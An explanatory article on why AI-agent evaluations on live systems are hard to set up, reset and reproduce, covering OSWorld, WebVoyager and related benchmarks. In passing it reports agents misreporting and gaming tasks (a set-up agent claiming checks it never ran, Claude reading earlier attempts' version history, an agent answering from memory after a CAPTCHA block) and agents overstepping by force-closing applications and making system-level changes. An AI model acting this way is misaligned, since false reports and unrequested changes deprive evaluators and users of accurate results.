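# Why AI evaluations on real-world systems are hard to build, run and reproduce

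## What a test of an AI agent consists of, and what a sealed code test makes easy

An AI agent is an AI model that works towards a goal by repeatedly taking an action and seeing the result. It may write and run programs, click through websites, answer email or move a robot arm. Companies test agents to decide whether to sell or buy them, and governments test them to learn what risks they pose.

Many of these tests run in a sealed environment on the evaluator's own computers, where a program sets the starting conditions, checks the result and deletes everything afterwards. Other tests use live systems, which are websites, services, machines or places in real use that the evaluator does not fully control. These tests matter because much of the work people want from agents happens on live systems. They are also far harder to run, and the reasons are easiest to see by comparison with sealed tests,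 which present few obstacles.

### The parts of a test

Every agent test starts from a task, which is an instruction plus a criterion for success. For example, the task might be to book a double room in Lisbon for two nights for under 300 euros. The environment is everything the agent can observe or change during the test, such as files, web pages or the furniture in a room. The starting state is the environment's condition when the agent begins. For the Lisbon booking, that includes which rooms are free, what they cost and whether anyone has already logged in.

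A language model by itself only takes in text or images and produces text. The scaffold (many papers say "harness") is the software around the model that shows it the environment, carries out its actions and enforces limits such as a maximum number of steps. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, points out that evaluating "an agent" means evaluating the model and the scaffold working together, so a score reflects both.

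Scaffolds differ in what they show the model. Some connect it to an API (application programming interface), a set of commands that one program uses to request data or actions from another without going through a screen. Others send it screenshots and turn its replies into mouse clicks and keystrokes. Still others give it the accessibility tree, a structured text description of the buttons, fields and labels on a screen, which browsers and operating systems maintain for the screen-reading software that blind people use.

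A run is one attempt by one agent at one task, from starting state to grade. The grader is the program, model or person that decides whether the run succeeded. Anthropic distinguishes the transcript, the full record of a run, from the outcome, the state of the environment when the run ends. Which of these the grader checks matters because an agent may say it has booked a flight when there is no reservation in the database.

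### A sealed code test from start to finish

A sandbox is an isolated computing environment that limits what the agent's actions can reach. Evaluators mostly use containers or virtual machines as sandboxes. A container packages a program with the files it needs and shares the core of the host computer's operating system, so it starts quickly and uses few resources. A virtual machine imitates an entire computer with its own operating system. It uses more resources, but it can give the agent an ordinary desktop. Both start from an image, a stored snapshot of all the files in the sandbox.

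In a sealed code test, the agent does a programming task in a sandbox without internet access, and a program grades the work. SWE-bench, a well-known collection of programming tasks, illustrates most of the parts of such a test. Each task pairs a real problem report from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, with the repository (the project's folder of code) as it was when someone filed the report.

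The evaluator first prepares the image. SWE-bench's *Evaluation Harness Reference* describes three layers: a base with the programming language and its tools, a middle layer with the other software the repository depends on, and a top layer with the settings for the particular problem. Many tasks share the lower layers, so the evaluator does not have to rebuild them for each task.

In the version that EvalScope's *SWE-bench_Pro* documents, each task gets its own container, where the agent explores the repository, edits source files and submits a patch, which is a file listing its changes. The grader applies the patch to a copy of the code and runs unit tests, short programs that each check whether one piece of the code behaves as it should. The agent never sees these tests, which the research organisation Epoch AI explains are the same ones that validated the human developer's fix. *RRSI*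 (2026), a paper on automatically improving scaffolds, sets out two conditions for success. Tests that failed because of the reported problem must now pass, and tests that passed before must still pass, so an agent cannot succeed by fixing one function and breaking another.

Finally, the evaluator deletes the container. In *TerminalWorld* (2026), a benchmark of command-line tasks, every task runs in a fresh container with the network switched off, and the software deletes the container afterwards.

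### Six properties

This arrangement gives the evaluator six things that are easy to take for granted.

The first is a known starting state, because the image determines every file the agent will find and the evaluator can inspect them all beforehand. With leftovers from earlier runs, the starting state would no longer be known. They can make a good agent fail by filling the disk, or let a poor one succeed by exposing a solution. Anthropic has seen Claude gain an unfair advantage by reading the version history from previous attempts.

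Resetting the environment to the same starting state before each run keeps such leftovers out. Containers make this easy because testers can throw one away and start another, without having to work out what the agent changed or undo it.

A test also needs a fixed version of its environment. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, advise evaluators to freeze the environment when they release a benchmark and to avoid external websites that keep changing. Even containers require some care, because evaluators often refer to a container image by a tag, a readable name such as "latest", and a publisher can later attach the same tag to different contents. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, accept only a digest as a full identification. A digest is a fingerprint calculated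 from the image's contents, so it changes when they do.

The grader can also inspect the whole test environment. It can open any file, query any database and run the finished code, so it can look for damage as well as success. Zhu and colleagues recommend checking the parts of the environment that should have stayed the same as well as the part that should have changed. The agent should not be able to inspect the grader, because it could then read the answers instead of solving the problem. *DocOps* (2026), a benchmark of document editing, separates the two by giving the agent a workspace and starting the grader only after the agent has exited.

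A sealed code test is isolated from outsiders, so the agent can't, for example, email a customer by mistake. At worst, it ruins a container that the evaluator was going to delete anyway. Isolation also prevents outsiders from changing the environment during a run.

Copies of an image do not affect one another, so the evaluator can easily run tests in parallel. A hundred agents can attempt the same task at once, each in its own copy, and the practical limit is the hardware. SWE-bench lets the user choose how many evaluations run side by side and warns only that too many will compete for the machine's resources.

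Even with this control, a test can be flawed. Unit tests can miss a faulty patch, and a set-up mistake can let an agent pass without the skill being tested. But when something looks wrong, the evaluator can stop, examine everything and start again from the same point. Evaluators gradually lose this ability as tests move outside the container.

### Booking a hotel room in five settings

Suppose an evaluator wants to test whether an agent can book a hotel room, and starts with a sealed container. She writes a small database of hotels, rooms and prices, and an API with commands to search and reserve. After the run, the grader checks for one reservation with the right dates and price. This test has all six properties, but the agent encounters a date picker, cookie banner or sold-out room only if the evaluator thought to include one.

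The evaluator can make the errand more lifelike with a replica, a copy of a real website or service that she hosts and can reset. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of long computer tasks, includes such an errand on a travel site called TravelHub, apparently built for the benchmark. The agent must find the booking page for the hotel Le Meurice and select the Deluxe Suite, stopping before the guest's personal details are entered. Because the evaluator owns the replica's server, she still controls the starting state, the version and what the grader can see, and the test stays isolated. Resets and parallel runs become harder, though. A reset must restore the site's database, its login sessions and the browser together, and each parallel run needs its own copy of the site, or one agent could take the room another is trying to book.

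The third setting is a virtual machine with internet access. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), the predecessor of the benchmark with the TravelHub errand, gives agents a desktop computer of this kind. One of its tasks, which Epoch AI singles out as particularly brittle, is to find the cheapest New York hotel for two adults for the coming weekend on the travel site TripAdvisor. The evaluator can restore the desktop exactly but has no control over TripAdvisor. The clearest loss is the fixed version, because the grader looks for elements at exact positions in the web page's code, and a redesign of the site would make the task unsolvable even for an agent that found the right hotel. The starting state is also only partly reproducible, since prices change and "the coming weekend" means new dates every week. The grader can still inspect the whole desktop, but only the part of the website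 that reaches the browser. The agent is no longer fully isolated, though a search does little harm to anyone, and parallel runs all depend on the same site even if each has its own desktop.

In a live-site test, the agent has to book the room on the hotel's own web pages. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026), which opens with an agent trying to book three nights at a resort within a fixed budget, uses live sites to compare merchants' websites while holding the agent's task constant. Comparing agents this way is harder. The starting state is whatever the hotel is offering at that minute. The evaluator can't query the hotel's database, so the grader has to judge from screenshots and page text. She can clear her own browser between runs, but not the site's record of her visits. Running tests in parallel can trigger the site's defenses, since fifty simultaneous visitors from one address look like an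 attack. The site may respond with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from programs, or with a rate limit, a cap on requests in a given period. A run in which the system refuses the agent access like this is called a blocked run, and it reveals little about whether the agent could have booked the room.

The last step is a live account with real payment. *ClawBench* (2026), a benchmark of everyday online tasks, comes close. It gives the agent payment details and an email account for registering on sites and receiving verification codes. If a task calls for a payment, the agent must press the payment button to pass, but the payment is set up to fail. The evaluator can therefore repeat the task without buying anything, but the benchmark doesn't test a completed purchase.

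If the agent books with a working card, the hotel takes a room off sale and a bank moves money. The evaluator can no longer reset the test easily, because cancelling is another transaction that may carry a fee, and the account may keep a record of both the booking and the cancellation. The test is no longer isolated either, since every successful run has side effects, which are changes it leaves in the world outside the test. Parallel runs may each need their own account, phone number and card. The grader can see slightly more of the outcome, though, because the evaluator can read her own booking page, mailbox and card statement.

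Suppose instead that a robot has to carry the guest's suitcase from the lobby to the room. The suitcase can't be restored from a saved image, so a person has to bring it back after each run and set it down in roughly the same spot. By then the battery is a little lower and the light from the windows has changed. The robot itself also changes slightly as its wheels wear. Cameras record only some of what happened. Doing two runs at the same time requires a second robot and probably a second corridor. Isolation is the only property of the sealed code test that money can still buy, by fencing off a stretch of laboratory floor, but then the test no longer takes place in a hotel.

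No sharp line divides this range into code tests and real-world tests. The desktop errand involves both a machine that the evaluator can restore and a website that she cannot. Sealed containers also suffer infrastructure failures, in which the test equipment spoils a run. *TerminalWorld* sets aside as errors the cases in which a container starts too slowly or the agent's software will not install. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) classifies tests along five dimensions: contact with live users, services or platforms; the length and complexity of the task; the number of tasks; whether people may step in to help; and whether the evaluators study the agent's behaviour closely or just compute a score. No single dimension settles the classification. The paper places a project in which agents spent weeks writing a compiler (a program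 that translates source code into a form a computer can run) at the open-world end, even though the work took place in a sandbox.

### Repeating, reproducing and generalising

Losing control of the environment affects three different goals, which people often group together as "reproducible results". Scientific bodies do not agree on the terms for them. ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging*, a guide from the main professional society for computing, uses "repeatability" for researchers getting their own result again, and "reproducibility" for an independent group getting it with the original materials. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) adds "generalizability", the extent to which a result holds in other contexts or populations.

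Repeating a run of an agent test means that the same evaluator gives the same agent the same task again. Evaluators can't expect identical behaviour, even in a sealed container. They can set a model's "temperature", which controls how much chance enters its choice of words, to zero, but *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns that outputs still vary, for instance because of how a provider batches requests. But a sealed test gives the agent the same problem each time, so a change in the success rate over many runs has fewer possible causes.

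Reproducing a published score is harder, because another group has to assemble the same test from what the first group released. Moghadasi and Ghaderi describe the score as depending jointly on the model, the scaffold, the environment image, the stopping rule and the grader. They began their work after finding two reports with different SWE-bench scores for nominally the same model. The reports had used different scaffolds, and the published material did not show whether the scores were comparable. They also want papers to state the date of each run, because a provider can redirect a model's name to a newer version.

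Generalising, which the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science calls external validity, means that the score predicts how the agent will do in real use. A score can be repeatable and reproducible without generalising. An evaluator who keeps her scaffold private can repeat a sealed test every night, but nobody else can reproduce her score. If she publishes everything about her miniature hotel database, any laboratory can reproduce the score, but it may still predict poorly how well the agent makes bookings on real websites.

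A live booking, by contrast, closely resembles real use but is hard to reproduce, because next month the room will have gone and the page may have changed. Even a realistic result may not generalise, since one success at one hotel on one afternoon is a very small sample. Kapoor and colleagues accept the loss of reproducibility because they think standardisation is one reason benchmarks fail to measure the abilities people care about. This trade-off makes sense for someone asking whether any agent can do a job at all, but much less for a buyer choosing between two agents, because with only a few runs of each, chance can outweigh the difference between them.

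## Setting up and resetting a desktop computer

An evaluator can isolate a desktop computer without resetting it to the same starting state before each run, and vice versa. A laptop with its network cable unplugged is well isolated, but its word processor may open with an offer to recover a document from a crash the day before. A rented cloud machine can start every run with an identical disk even though it has full internet access.

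Resetting a desktop is harder than setting it up. A sealed code test starts from little more than a set of files, but a desktop's starting state also includes which programs are running, which window is in front and where the text cursor is. Very little of this is stored on disk, so the evaluator has to recreate it for every run.

### From a saved disk to the first screenshot

A run usually begins from a snapshot, a saved copy of the virtual machine's disk. Restoring it removes the previous agent's changes, and there can be many. *OSWorld 2.0* reports that the model Claude Opus 4.7 made system-level changes in 35 of 108 tasks and force-closed applications in 12. In one run, an agent repeatedly killed the office program LibreOffice and ignored its warnings about recovering documents. If the next run had started from that disk, one of those warnings might have been on the screen.

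The machine then boots, and the scaffold follows the task's set-up instructions. In *OSWorld* these are in a configuration file that covers the whole run, from preparing the task to collecting files afterwards and calling the grading function. To prepare the task, the scaffold may copy files onto the machine, open them in the right applications and press keys to get an application into the state the task requires. Once the set-up is finished, the scaffold takes a screenshot and hands over to the agent.

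Each step depends on the previous one having finished, which is hard to detect. A window can appear some time before it accepts keystrokes. The scaffold can wait for a fixed number of seconds, but this wastes time on a fast machine and fails on a slow one. It can instead keep checking for a sign that the application is ready, but someone has to find a reliable sign for each application. Some virtualisation software avoids the problem by saving the machine's memory along with its disk, so that the machine resumes with its windows already open. These snapshots are larger than disk-only ones, though, and generally work only with the software that made them.

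In a sealed code test, the same steps take almost no time. A new container has no operating system to boot, no windows to open and no cursor to position, so the agent can usually run its first command within seconds. Most of the work is in building the image, which the evaluator does once rather than before every run. The evaluator also knows when a container fails to start, whereas a half-prepared desktop looks much like a working one, so the agent carries on and fails, and the failure counts against its score.

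### The first OSWorld and its repair

OSWorld shows how much work this can take. XLANG Lab, a research group at the University of Hong Kong, released it in April 2024 with 369 tasks on Ubuntu, a version of the Linux operating system. The best model at the time completed 12.24% of them, compared with about 72% for people. XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) reports that the team spent more than 400 hours on four rounds of checks before the 2024 release. Over the next 15 months, outside organisations including OpenAI, Anthropic and Moonshot AI still reported about 300 faults.

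Fixing the faults in the tasks took about ten people roughly two months. If they worked full time, that is a little over one person-day per task, on top of the original checks. Many of the faults came from changed websites, ambiguous instructions or overly strict graders, but others corrupted the starting state before the agent acted.

In one task, the agent must copy a screenshot from the desktop to the cursor's position in a document. The set-up file opens the document in LibreOffice Writer, then presses the down key eight times, a hundredth of a second apart, to move the cursor from the first line to the ninth. If Writer is still loading, some or all of the key presses have no effect and the cursor stays too high. An agent that then inserts the picture at the cursor, as instructed, can fail because the grader checks for it on line nine. The task doesn't need the internet, so disconnecting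 the machine would not have prevented this problem.

OSWorld's commands for opening files returned without waiting for the file to open, so the team changed them to wait. It also adjusted the pauses between actions to suit particular types of rented machine. This is a weaker remedy, since an evaluator with a slower machine may have to adjust them again. The team also had to install a full set of fonts because missing ones altered the layout of documents and slides.

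### Fifty desktops at once

The first version was also slow to run. Evaluators downloaded disk files and ran them on their own computers with VMware, a commercial program for running virtual machines. The desktops used much of the computer's capacity, and a full evaluation took more than ten hours. VMware also became harder to download after the chip company Broadcom bought it. In the summer of 2024, the team switched to QEMU, a free program that does the same job, and ran it inside Docker containers. A single server could then run 8 or even 16 desktops at once.

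The July 2025 version moved to AWS, Amazon's cloud service, where it can run up to 50 desktops at once and finish an evaluation in under an hour. XLANG Lab took the idea from WindowsAgentArena, a benchmark of tasks on Microsoft Windows, which had used cloud machines to cut an evaluation from more than ten hours to 20 minutes. XLANG Lab had also found that the speed of an evaluator's computer could affect an agent's results. Renting cloud machines removes this reason for scores to differ, because two groups can use the same type of machine.

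But running in the cloud introduced another timing problem. When AWS creates a disk from a snapshot, it fetches each part only when the machine first reads it, so the first launch of any program is slow. LibreOffice took a full minute to open. Creating a fresh machine is the most thorough way to reset, but it causes this delay every time. To reduce the delay, the team cut the disk image from 50 GB to 25 GB and adjusted the disk's speed settings.

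OSWorld's local machines have a password that is very easy to guess, which does little harm on a researcher's own computer. The project sets a different password for cloud machines because strangers on the internet might try to break in. Some tasks require the agent to enter the password, so the scaffold must be given the right one for the machine it is using.

Another weak point was outside the machine altogether. The set-up process downloaded each task's starting files from Google Drive, which also held the reference answers for grading. When too many people downloaded them, Google Drive temporarily blocked everyone, so heavy use of the benchmark could stop it from working. The team moved the files to Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and datasets. That has worked better, but a set-up script that fetches files from another company's server still depends on a live system. An evaluator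 can remove this dependence by keeping her own copies. (Eight tasks that use Google Drive itself remain troublesome enough that the project lets evaluators leave them out.)

Many users had been fixing OSWorld privately. XLANG Lab found that people who discovered a fault had little reason to report it, and that some groups ended up with their own versions of the environment or changed tasks in ways that raised their scores. The lab now offers to run other groups' agents on its own platform and publishes those results separately as verified. To take part, a group normally has to share its agent's code and allow the lab to disclose it, but the model can stay private.

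### How OSWorld 2.0 sets up a task

In 2025 the OSWorld team wrote that, if it were starting again, it would build more simulated environments for tasks that depend on things outside its control. *OSWorld 2.0*, released in June 2026, does this with 31 websites that the evaluator hosts. Its 108 tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, compared with about two minutes in the original.

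Long tasks need elaborate starting states. For example, a reimbursement task comes with email receipts, bank charges, an earlier expense report and a policy document, and the names, dates and amounts have to agree across all of them. Mistakes are particularly damaging because 39 of the tasks contain conflicting or outdated information on purpose, so an agent could not tell whether a wrong date was an annotator's typo or a deliberate part of the task.

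Each website stores its state as JSON, a plain-text format for structured data. Before a run, the set-up program writes the required state, such as the messages already in an inbox, whereas on a live site the evaluator would have to build up a plausible account history by hand. The program then launches the website in a container. The website saves everything the agent does under an identifier kept in a browser cookie, so many agents can use one copy at the same time without seeing each other's changes. After the run, the grader reads the final state directly, along with any files the agent uploaded, and a reset can delete both together.

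Most of the sites have invented names, such as MailHub for a copy of Gmail, partly so that an agent that closes a tab doesn't go to the real Gmail by mistake. The agent can reach real sites because it has full access to the open web for searching and browsing. The environment is only partly isolated, so search results can change from one run to the next.

Some of the remaining variation is deliberate. In ten tasks, new emails or chat messages arrive while the agent is working and may change what it has to do. The evaluator controls these messages and can repeat them. Six other tasks have screens that keep moving. In one, a pop-up advertisement drifts across a hotel booking page, and its close button has moved by the time the agent has studied a screenshot and clicked. The scaffold pauses for three seconds after each action, and the model's thinking time adds to the delay. Even if a reset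 gives two runs the same starting state, they can still diverge because the model's provider was busier during one of them and the model responded more slowly.

Hosting the websites did not remove every fault either. In the paper, GPT-5.5 labelled the problems in 108 runs by each of four models, and people checked the labels. One label covers failures that plausibly involved a mismatch between the task's intended state and what the environment or grader recorded, for example because of a bad reset, an expired session or a missing file. It applied to 33 runs by MiniMax M3, 43 by Claude Opus 4.7 and 46 each by GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. At 31% to 43% of runs, these failures are too common to dismiss as occasional glitches, but the figures aren't failure rates for resetting, since the label also covers faulty grading and requires only a plausible link.

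The 2025 repair altered OSWorld in place, so scores from before and after it are not comparable. OSWorld 2.0 instead puts corrections into a new release and leaves the old one unchanged. Each release comes with a manifest, a list that specifies the versions of the tasks, websites, software and disk images.

Outside groups can now start from nearly the same point. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), a paper on scaffolds for long tasks, used the same release as the original experiments. But some tasks include a simulated user, a language model that answers the agent's questions. The original experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.6 for this role, while *LongHorizon-Harness* used Qwen 3.7-Plus. The simulated user is part of the environment in those tasks, so restoring the same disk and websites does not fully restore the test.

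### Current scores

Agents now score close to the maximum on the repaired OSWorld. The best result at its relaunch in July 2025 was 60.8%. By 7 August 2026, an agent from the company Intelligence Indeed had reached 90.2%, according to Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which reproduces the official results. Claude Fable 5 scored 86.0% without the accessibility tree or a separate channel for running code. Both scores are above the human score of about 72%, which was measured in the original study, before the repairs.

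Remaining set-up faults matter more as scores rise. An agent that scored 12% failed about 325 of the 369 tasks, and a dozen badly prepared desktops accounted for few of those failures. The same dozen would account for a third of the failures at a score of 90%, when an agent fails only about 36 tasks.

On OSWorld 2.0, the best agent in the June 2026 paper, Claude Opus 4.8, fully completed 20.6% of tasks and scored 54.8% with partial credit. Epoch AI charts the full-completion rate. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a score of 72.6% for the model of that name at roughly 40 minutes per task, up from 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The gain over Claude Opus 4.8 would be 52 points if OpenAI's score counts only fully completed tasks, but 17.8 points if it includes partial credit. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* lists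 computer use among its improvements.

### Windows, Macs and phones

Many desktop tests use Ubuntu, partly because it is free to copy. *OSWorld* has 43 additional Windows tasks, but evaluators must activate a licensed copy of Windows to use them. Apple's licence allows macOS to run only on Apple's own computers, so evaluators cannot run it on ordinary cloud servers. The licence also limits the number of virtual copies on each computer, which makes it harder to run many tests at once.

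Phone platforms differ in a similar way. Google provides a free Android emulator that runs on ordinary computers and can save and restore snapshots. Apple's iPhone simulator needs a Mac and cannot install apps from the App Store, so testing everyday iPhone apps generally requires real phones. An evaluator can wipe a real phone, but this takes minutes and removes the apps and accounts that the next run needs.

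The choice of applications is also restricted. In *Gym-Anything*, Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck (2026) catalogued about 16,600 programs that people use at work in the United States. To be usable in a test environment, a program had to be free, have a graphical interface, and need neither an online account nor hardware they couldn't simulate. About 3,400 programs, or one in five, qualified. When an important program didn't qualify, they substituted the most similar one that did. This keeps the type of work in the test, but an agent that does well on the free substitute may still struggle with the paid program that offices use.

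### Environments built by coding agents

Preparing even one complicated program can take an expert weeks. A radiology program needs realistic scans, and an accounting system needs years of transactions. *Gym-Anything* uses AI agents to do this work and includes environments for 200 programs, with more than 10,000 tasks.

A creation agent researches the program, finds real data, writes the set-up scripts and launches the result. When it worked alone, it stopped early, filled databases with placeholder data, left programs on the wrong opening screen and claimed to have checked things that it hadn't. Aggarwal and colleagues therefore require it to produce evidence, such as screenshots and logs, which a separate audit agent compares with a checklist. The creation agent then fixes the faults, and the system stores what it has learned for the next program.

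The audit catches the most obvious errors, such as a claim that a program is ready when the screenshot shows a set-up wizard. It is less suited to timing faults like the one with OSWorld's cursor, because a screenshot records one successful start, and a timing fault may appear on only one start in twenty or only on a slower machine. Finding such a fault requires launching the environment many times and comparing the results. Both agents are also versions of Claude Opus, so they may miss the same errors.

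*Gym-Anything* also replaces hand-made snapshots with scripts. One script installs the program, a second configures it with data, and a third prepares the task. People can read the scripts, track changes to them and reuse the first two for every task on the same program. None of this is easy with a 25 GB disk image. The software saves a checkpoint after each stage and has run more than 400 environments at once.

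Snapshots still have one advantage over scripts, because they preserve the exact files. A script that installs LibreOffice on Ubuntu gets whichever version Ubuntu currently supplies, so two laboratories running it six months apart may test agents on different versions. An evaluator can avoid this by specifying exact versions and archiving the installation files, or by building the environment from scripts once and publishing the resulting image with its digest.

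## Live websites that change or refuse the agent

Amazon and Google decide which version of their websites visitors see and which visitors get in. An evaluator therefore can't archive one version of Amazon or Google Flights and install it again years later, as she can with LibreOffice.

This causes two problems. One is drift, meaning changes to a live system over time that alter a task's difficulty, its answer or whether anyone can do it. The other is blocked runs. A site can block a run with a CAPTCHA or a rate limit, as in the hotel example, or by banning the agent's network address. Both problems can make an agent fail when it has made no mistake. A failure is the agent's own if the task was possible and the site was open, but the agent misread a table, chose the wrong dates or gave up too early.

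Most failures in a sealed code test are the agent's fault, but failures on a live site can have different causes and still leave almost identical records. If an agent clicks a button five times and nothing happens, the page may have changed, the site may have stopped responding to automated visitors, or the agent may be clicking in the wrong place.

*WebFovea* (Han, 2026) describes an agent that came second in a web-browsing competition. Of 1,312 clicks the agent made, none landed in the right-hand quarter or the bottom quarter of the screen. The model's provider was shrinking each screenshot before the model saw it, so every click landed at three quarters of the intended distance from the top left corner. Anyone reading only the failed runs could easily have blamed the websites. A version that corrected the click positions and some other faults solved 20 of 24 tasks, compared with 8 before.

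A blocked run can also look like a success. An early version of Han's agent was blocked by a CAPTCHA and answered the question from memory. If the remembered answer is right, a grader that checks only answers will record a success even though the agent never entered the site.

### How tasks go stale

Page structure, content, dates and features can all change, and each kind of change tends to damage a different part of the test.

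A change in a website's page structure often breaks the grader. For example, a redesign of TripAdvisor would break the grader for OSWorld's hotel task. According to Epoch AI, most of OSWorld's other web tasks are less brittle, but many depend on a particular web address continuing to exist.

When a website's content changes, the stored answer can become wrong. WebVoyager, a 2024 benchmark of tasks on live websites, asks for locksmiths in Texas City that are "open now" but not open 24 hours. A correct answer at ten in the morning may be wrong by the evening, and an evaluator in another time zone may interpret "now" differently. Other content changes more slowly, such as a figure that a statistics office revises.

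A task can become impossible because its dates have passed, even if the website hasn't changed. Another WebVoyager task is to find a hotel in Bali for 1 to 4 January 2024. Booking sites no longer offer those nights, so anyone running the task has to change the dates in the instruction.

Websites also remove features. In early 2024, Google removed the links to its stored copies of web pages from its search results. A task that required an agent to open one of those links would have become impossible, and changing the task's date or correcting its answer would not have fixed it.

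### How much of a benchmark is affected

*WebHarbor* (2026), which presents a collection of replica websites, found that website changes had made 22% of WebVoyager's 643 tasks outdated. Bot detection blocked about 38% of the 300 tasks in Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark that covers 136 live sites. Both figures come from the paper's own experiments. The blocking rate in particular depends on the browser, location and date, so another laboratory could get a very different one. The paper also offers its replicas as the alternative to live testing, so evidence that live testing works badly helps its case.

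Han's figures come from WebRetriever, a benchmark of 1,550 tasks on 800 live sites. Han ran different versions of the agent on the benchmark's 100 public tasks, then sorted the tasks by their best outcome in any run. For 13 tasks, the reference answer did not match the live site. Some of these sites had updated their data, but in other cases the answer used a different definition, such as global warming potential over 100 years instead of 20. Such a mismatch is not drift, since the answer may have been doubtful from the start. The benchmark's paper appeared in July 2026 and Han's official runs took place around the end of August, so answers can go stale soon after publication, though they may have been recorded some time earlier.

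Another 16 sites were unreachable from Han's network, which can include network faults and regional restrictions as well as blocked runs. If the two groups don't overlap, 71 tasks had both a working site and a matching answer. In its best runs, the agent got about 55 tasks right, which is 55% of the full set but 77% of those 71.

About 10% of OSWorld's tasks rely on live data from the internet. The share is low partly because most of the tasks involve programs on the agent's own desktop. One of Epoch AI's two authors reviewed all 361 tasks, the other reviewed a random sample, and the published percentage reflects how often they agreed. It counts tasks that could drift, whereas WebHarbor's 22% counts tasks that already had.

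Tasks that involve several websites are more likely to be blocked, because a single refusal can ruin the whole run. *CAP* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents 420 tasks that span three websites on average and as many as 14. If each site had a 5% chance of refusing the agent, independently of the others, a three-site task would have a 14% chance of being blocked and a 14-site task about 51%.

### What an audit of WebVoyager found

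WebVoyager is a live benchmark of 643 tasks on 15 websites, including Amazon, GitHub, Google Flights and the course provider Coursera. It has not been actively maintained, so each of the many groups that use it has had to decide what to do about tasks that no longer work.

In *Emergence WebVoyager*, Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026) had two people independently examine every task, and compared 11 published results. They found 11 shortcomings, some in the wording of the tasks and others in how different groups had run them.

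More than 75 tasks contained fixed dates. Agent-E's developers moved these forward by eight months, while many other groups did not say how they handled them. The choice of dates affects difficulty because many booking sites make the user click through a calendar month by month. Agents do this poorly. In experiments by Xu and colleagues, selecting a date range was one of the lowest-scoring operations, at 0.11 on a scale from 0 to 1.

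Location also changed the tasks. The sports site ESPN shows or hides ice hockey on its homepage depending on the visitor's country, Amazon changes its language, and visitors in the European Union must handle cookie consent banners. Only three of the 11 results came with a stated location, two from India and one from the United States.

WebVoyager tried to exclude websites with CAPTCHAs, but two of its sites, Amazon and the Cambridge Dictionary, now sometimes show them or deny access to visitors that seem automated. In three of the 11 results, such blocks counted as failures. Akkil and colleagues could not establish how the other eight treated them, and those eight include the six highest scores, from 82% to 90.5%. The published information doesn't rule out lenient counting as the reason for these high scores, though the agents and models also differed.

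Some groups removed or rewrote tasks. The developers of Browser Use, an open-source agent, dropped 55 tasks as "impossible", though Akkil and colleagues judged many of these merely difficult. Browser Use scored 89% on the remaining 588. If the developers had kept the 55 tasks and the agent had failed them all, it would have scored about 81%. Skyvern, another agent developer, changed a request for a five-star cookie recipe to one with at least 4.5 stars, which is much easier to find.

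WebVoyager also starts the agent on a particular website without requiring it to stay there. An agent that can't use a recipe site can look for a vegetarian lasagne recipe elsewhere, which hides that the site has changed or refused it. Han's early agent could type in web addresses, and it got 58% of its correct answers through search engines and direct requests to websites' data services. The competition prohibited both, so Han removed the agent's ability to enter addresses.

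The revised benchmark, Emergence WebVoyager, has 535 tasks. Each specifies the website the agent must use, and an agent that finishes on another site fails. A script replaces fixed dates with relative ones, so the stay in the Bali hotel task now runs from 20 to 24 days after the test date. The locksmith task now specifies businesses open at 10 a.m. instead of "now". Akkil and colleagues also removed questions that a model could probably answer without browsing, such as the men's 100-metre world record. They estimated that about 15% of the original tasks could be answered this way. One new task is to find a press release about Adobe's 2023 results and report the company's earnings target for the next quarter.

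Evaluators may retry a task only if the failure clearly had an external cause, such as a CAPTCHA, a rate limit or a temporary outage. A person may step in only for a CAPTCHA on a website the task requires. The agent gets no second attempt after a reasoning or navigation mistake or a crash in its own software. Akkil and colleagues recommend connecting from a US address and recording a video of every run. Two researchers judge each result against written criteria, and agreed 95.9% of the time.

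### Operator's two scores

Akkil and colleagues used these rules to test Operator, a browser agent that OpenAI launched in January 2025. It completed 68.6% of the tasks, compared with the 87% OpenAI had reported on the original WebVoyager. Its success rate ranged from 100% on Apple's website to 35% on Booking.com, and individual tasks took from 29 seconds to nearly 23 minutes.

Chance explains little of the gap, because the usual margin of error for a score of 68.6% on 535 tasks is about four points in either direction.

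Harder tasks explain more of the drop in score, though probably not all of it. Suppose Operator solved all of the easy 15% of tasks in the original benchmark. To reach 87% overall, it would have had to solve about 85% of the rest, so removing the easy tasks would have lowered its score by only two points. If it also failed all of the roughly 10% of tasks in the new benchmark that involve deeper reasoning, longer navigation or fast-changing content, it would score about 76%, still more than seven points above the measured result. This calculation is rough because it assumes the remaining tasks are equally difficult in both versions, and the revision also changed how many tasks came from each website.

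The new protocol could account for much of the remainder. Operator had to finish on the named website and satisfy two human judges who followed explicit criteria. But other differences could also have lowered its score. OpenAI had left out an unknown number of tasks and had not disclosed how it graded the rest. Both the websites and Operator may have changed between the two evaluations. The rules on blocked runs probably raised the score, since they allowed help with CAPTCHAs and retries.

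Separating these causes would have required running the same version of Operator on both sets of tasks in the same week, with the same judges. Akkil and colleagues report no such comparison, and nobody can make one now, because OpenAI replaced Operator with a newer agent in ChatGPT later in 2025. The 68.6% is the better-documented score, but the gap does not show that OpenAI overstated Operator's ability by 18 points. Most of the paper's authors work for Emergence AI, which develops the competing Agent-E.

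### Counting blocked runs

Suppose an evaluator gives an agent 100 tasks. Websites block the agent on 20 of them, and it completes 60 of the other 80. Its score is 60% if she counts the blocked tasks as failures and 75% if she excludes them.

The next day she retries the 20 blocked tasks. The agent can now access the websites for 8 of them, and it completes 6. If she counts the 12 tasks that are still blocked as failures, its success rate rises from 60% to 66%, although the agent has not improved. If she excludes them, the rate stays at 75%, because 66 out of 88 is the same proportion as 60 out of 80.

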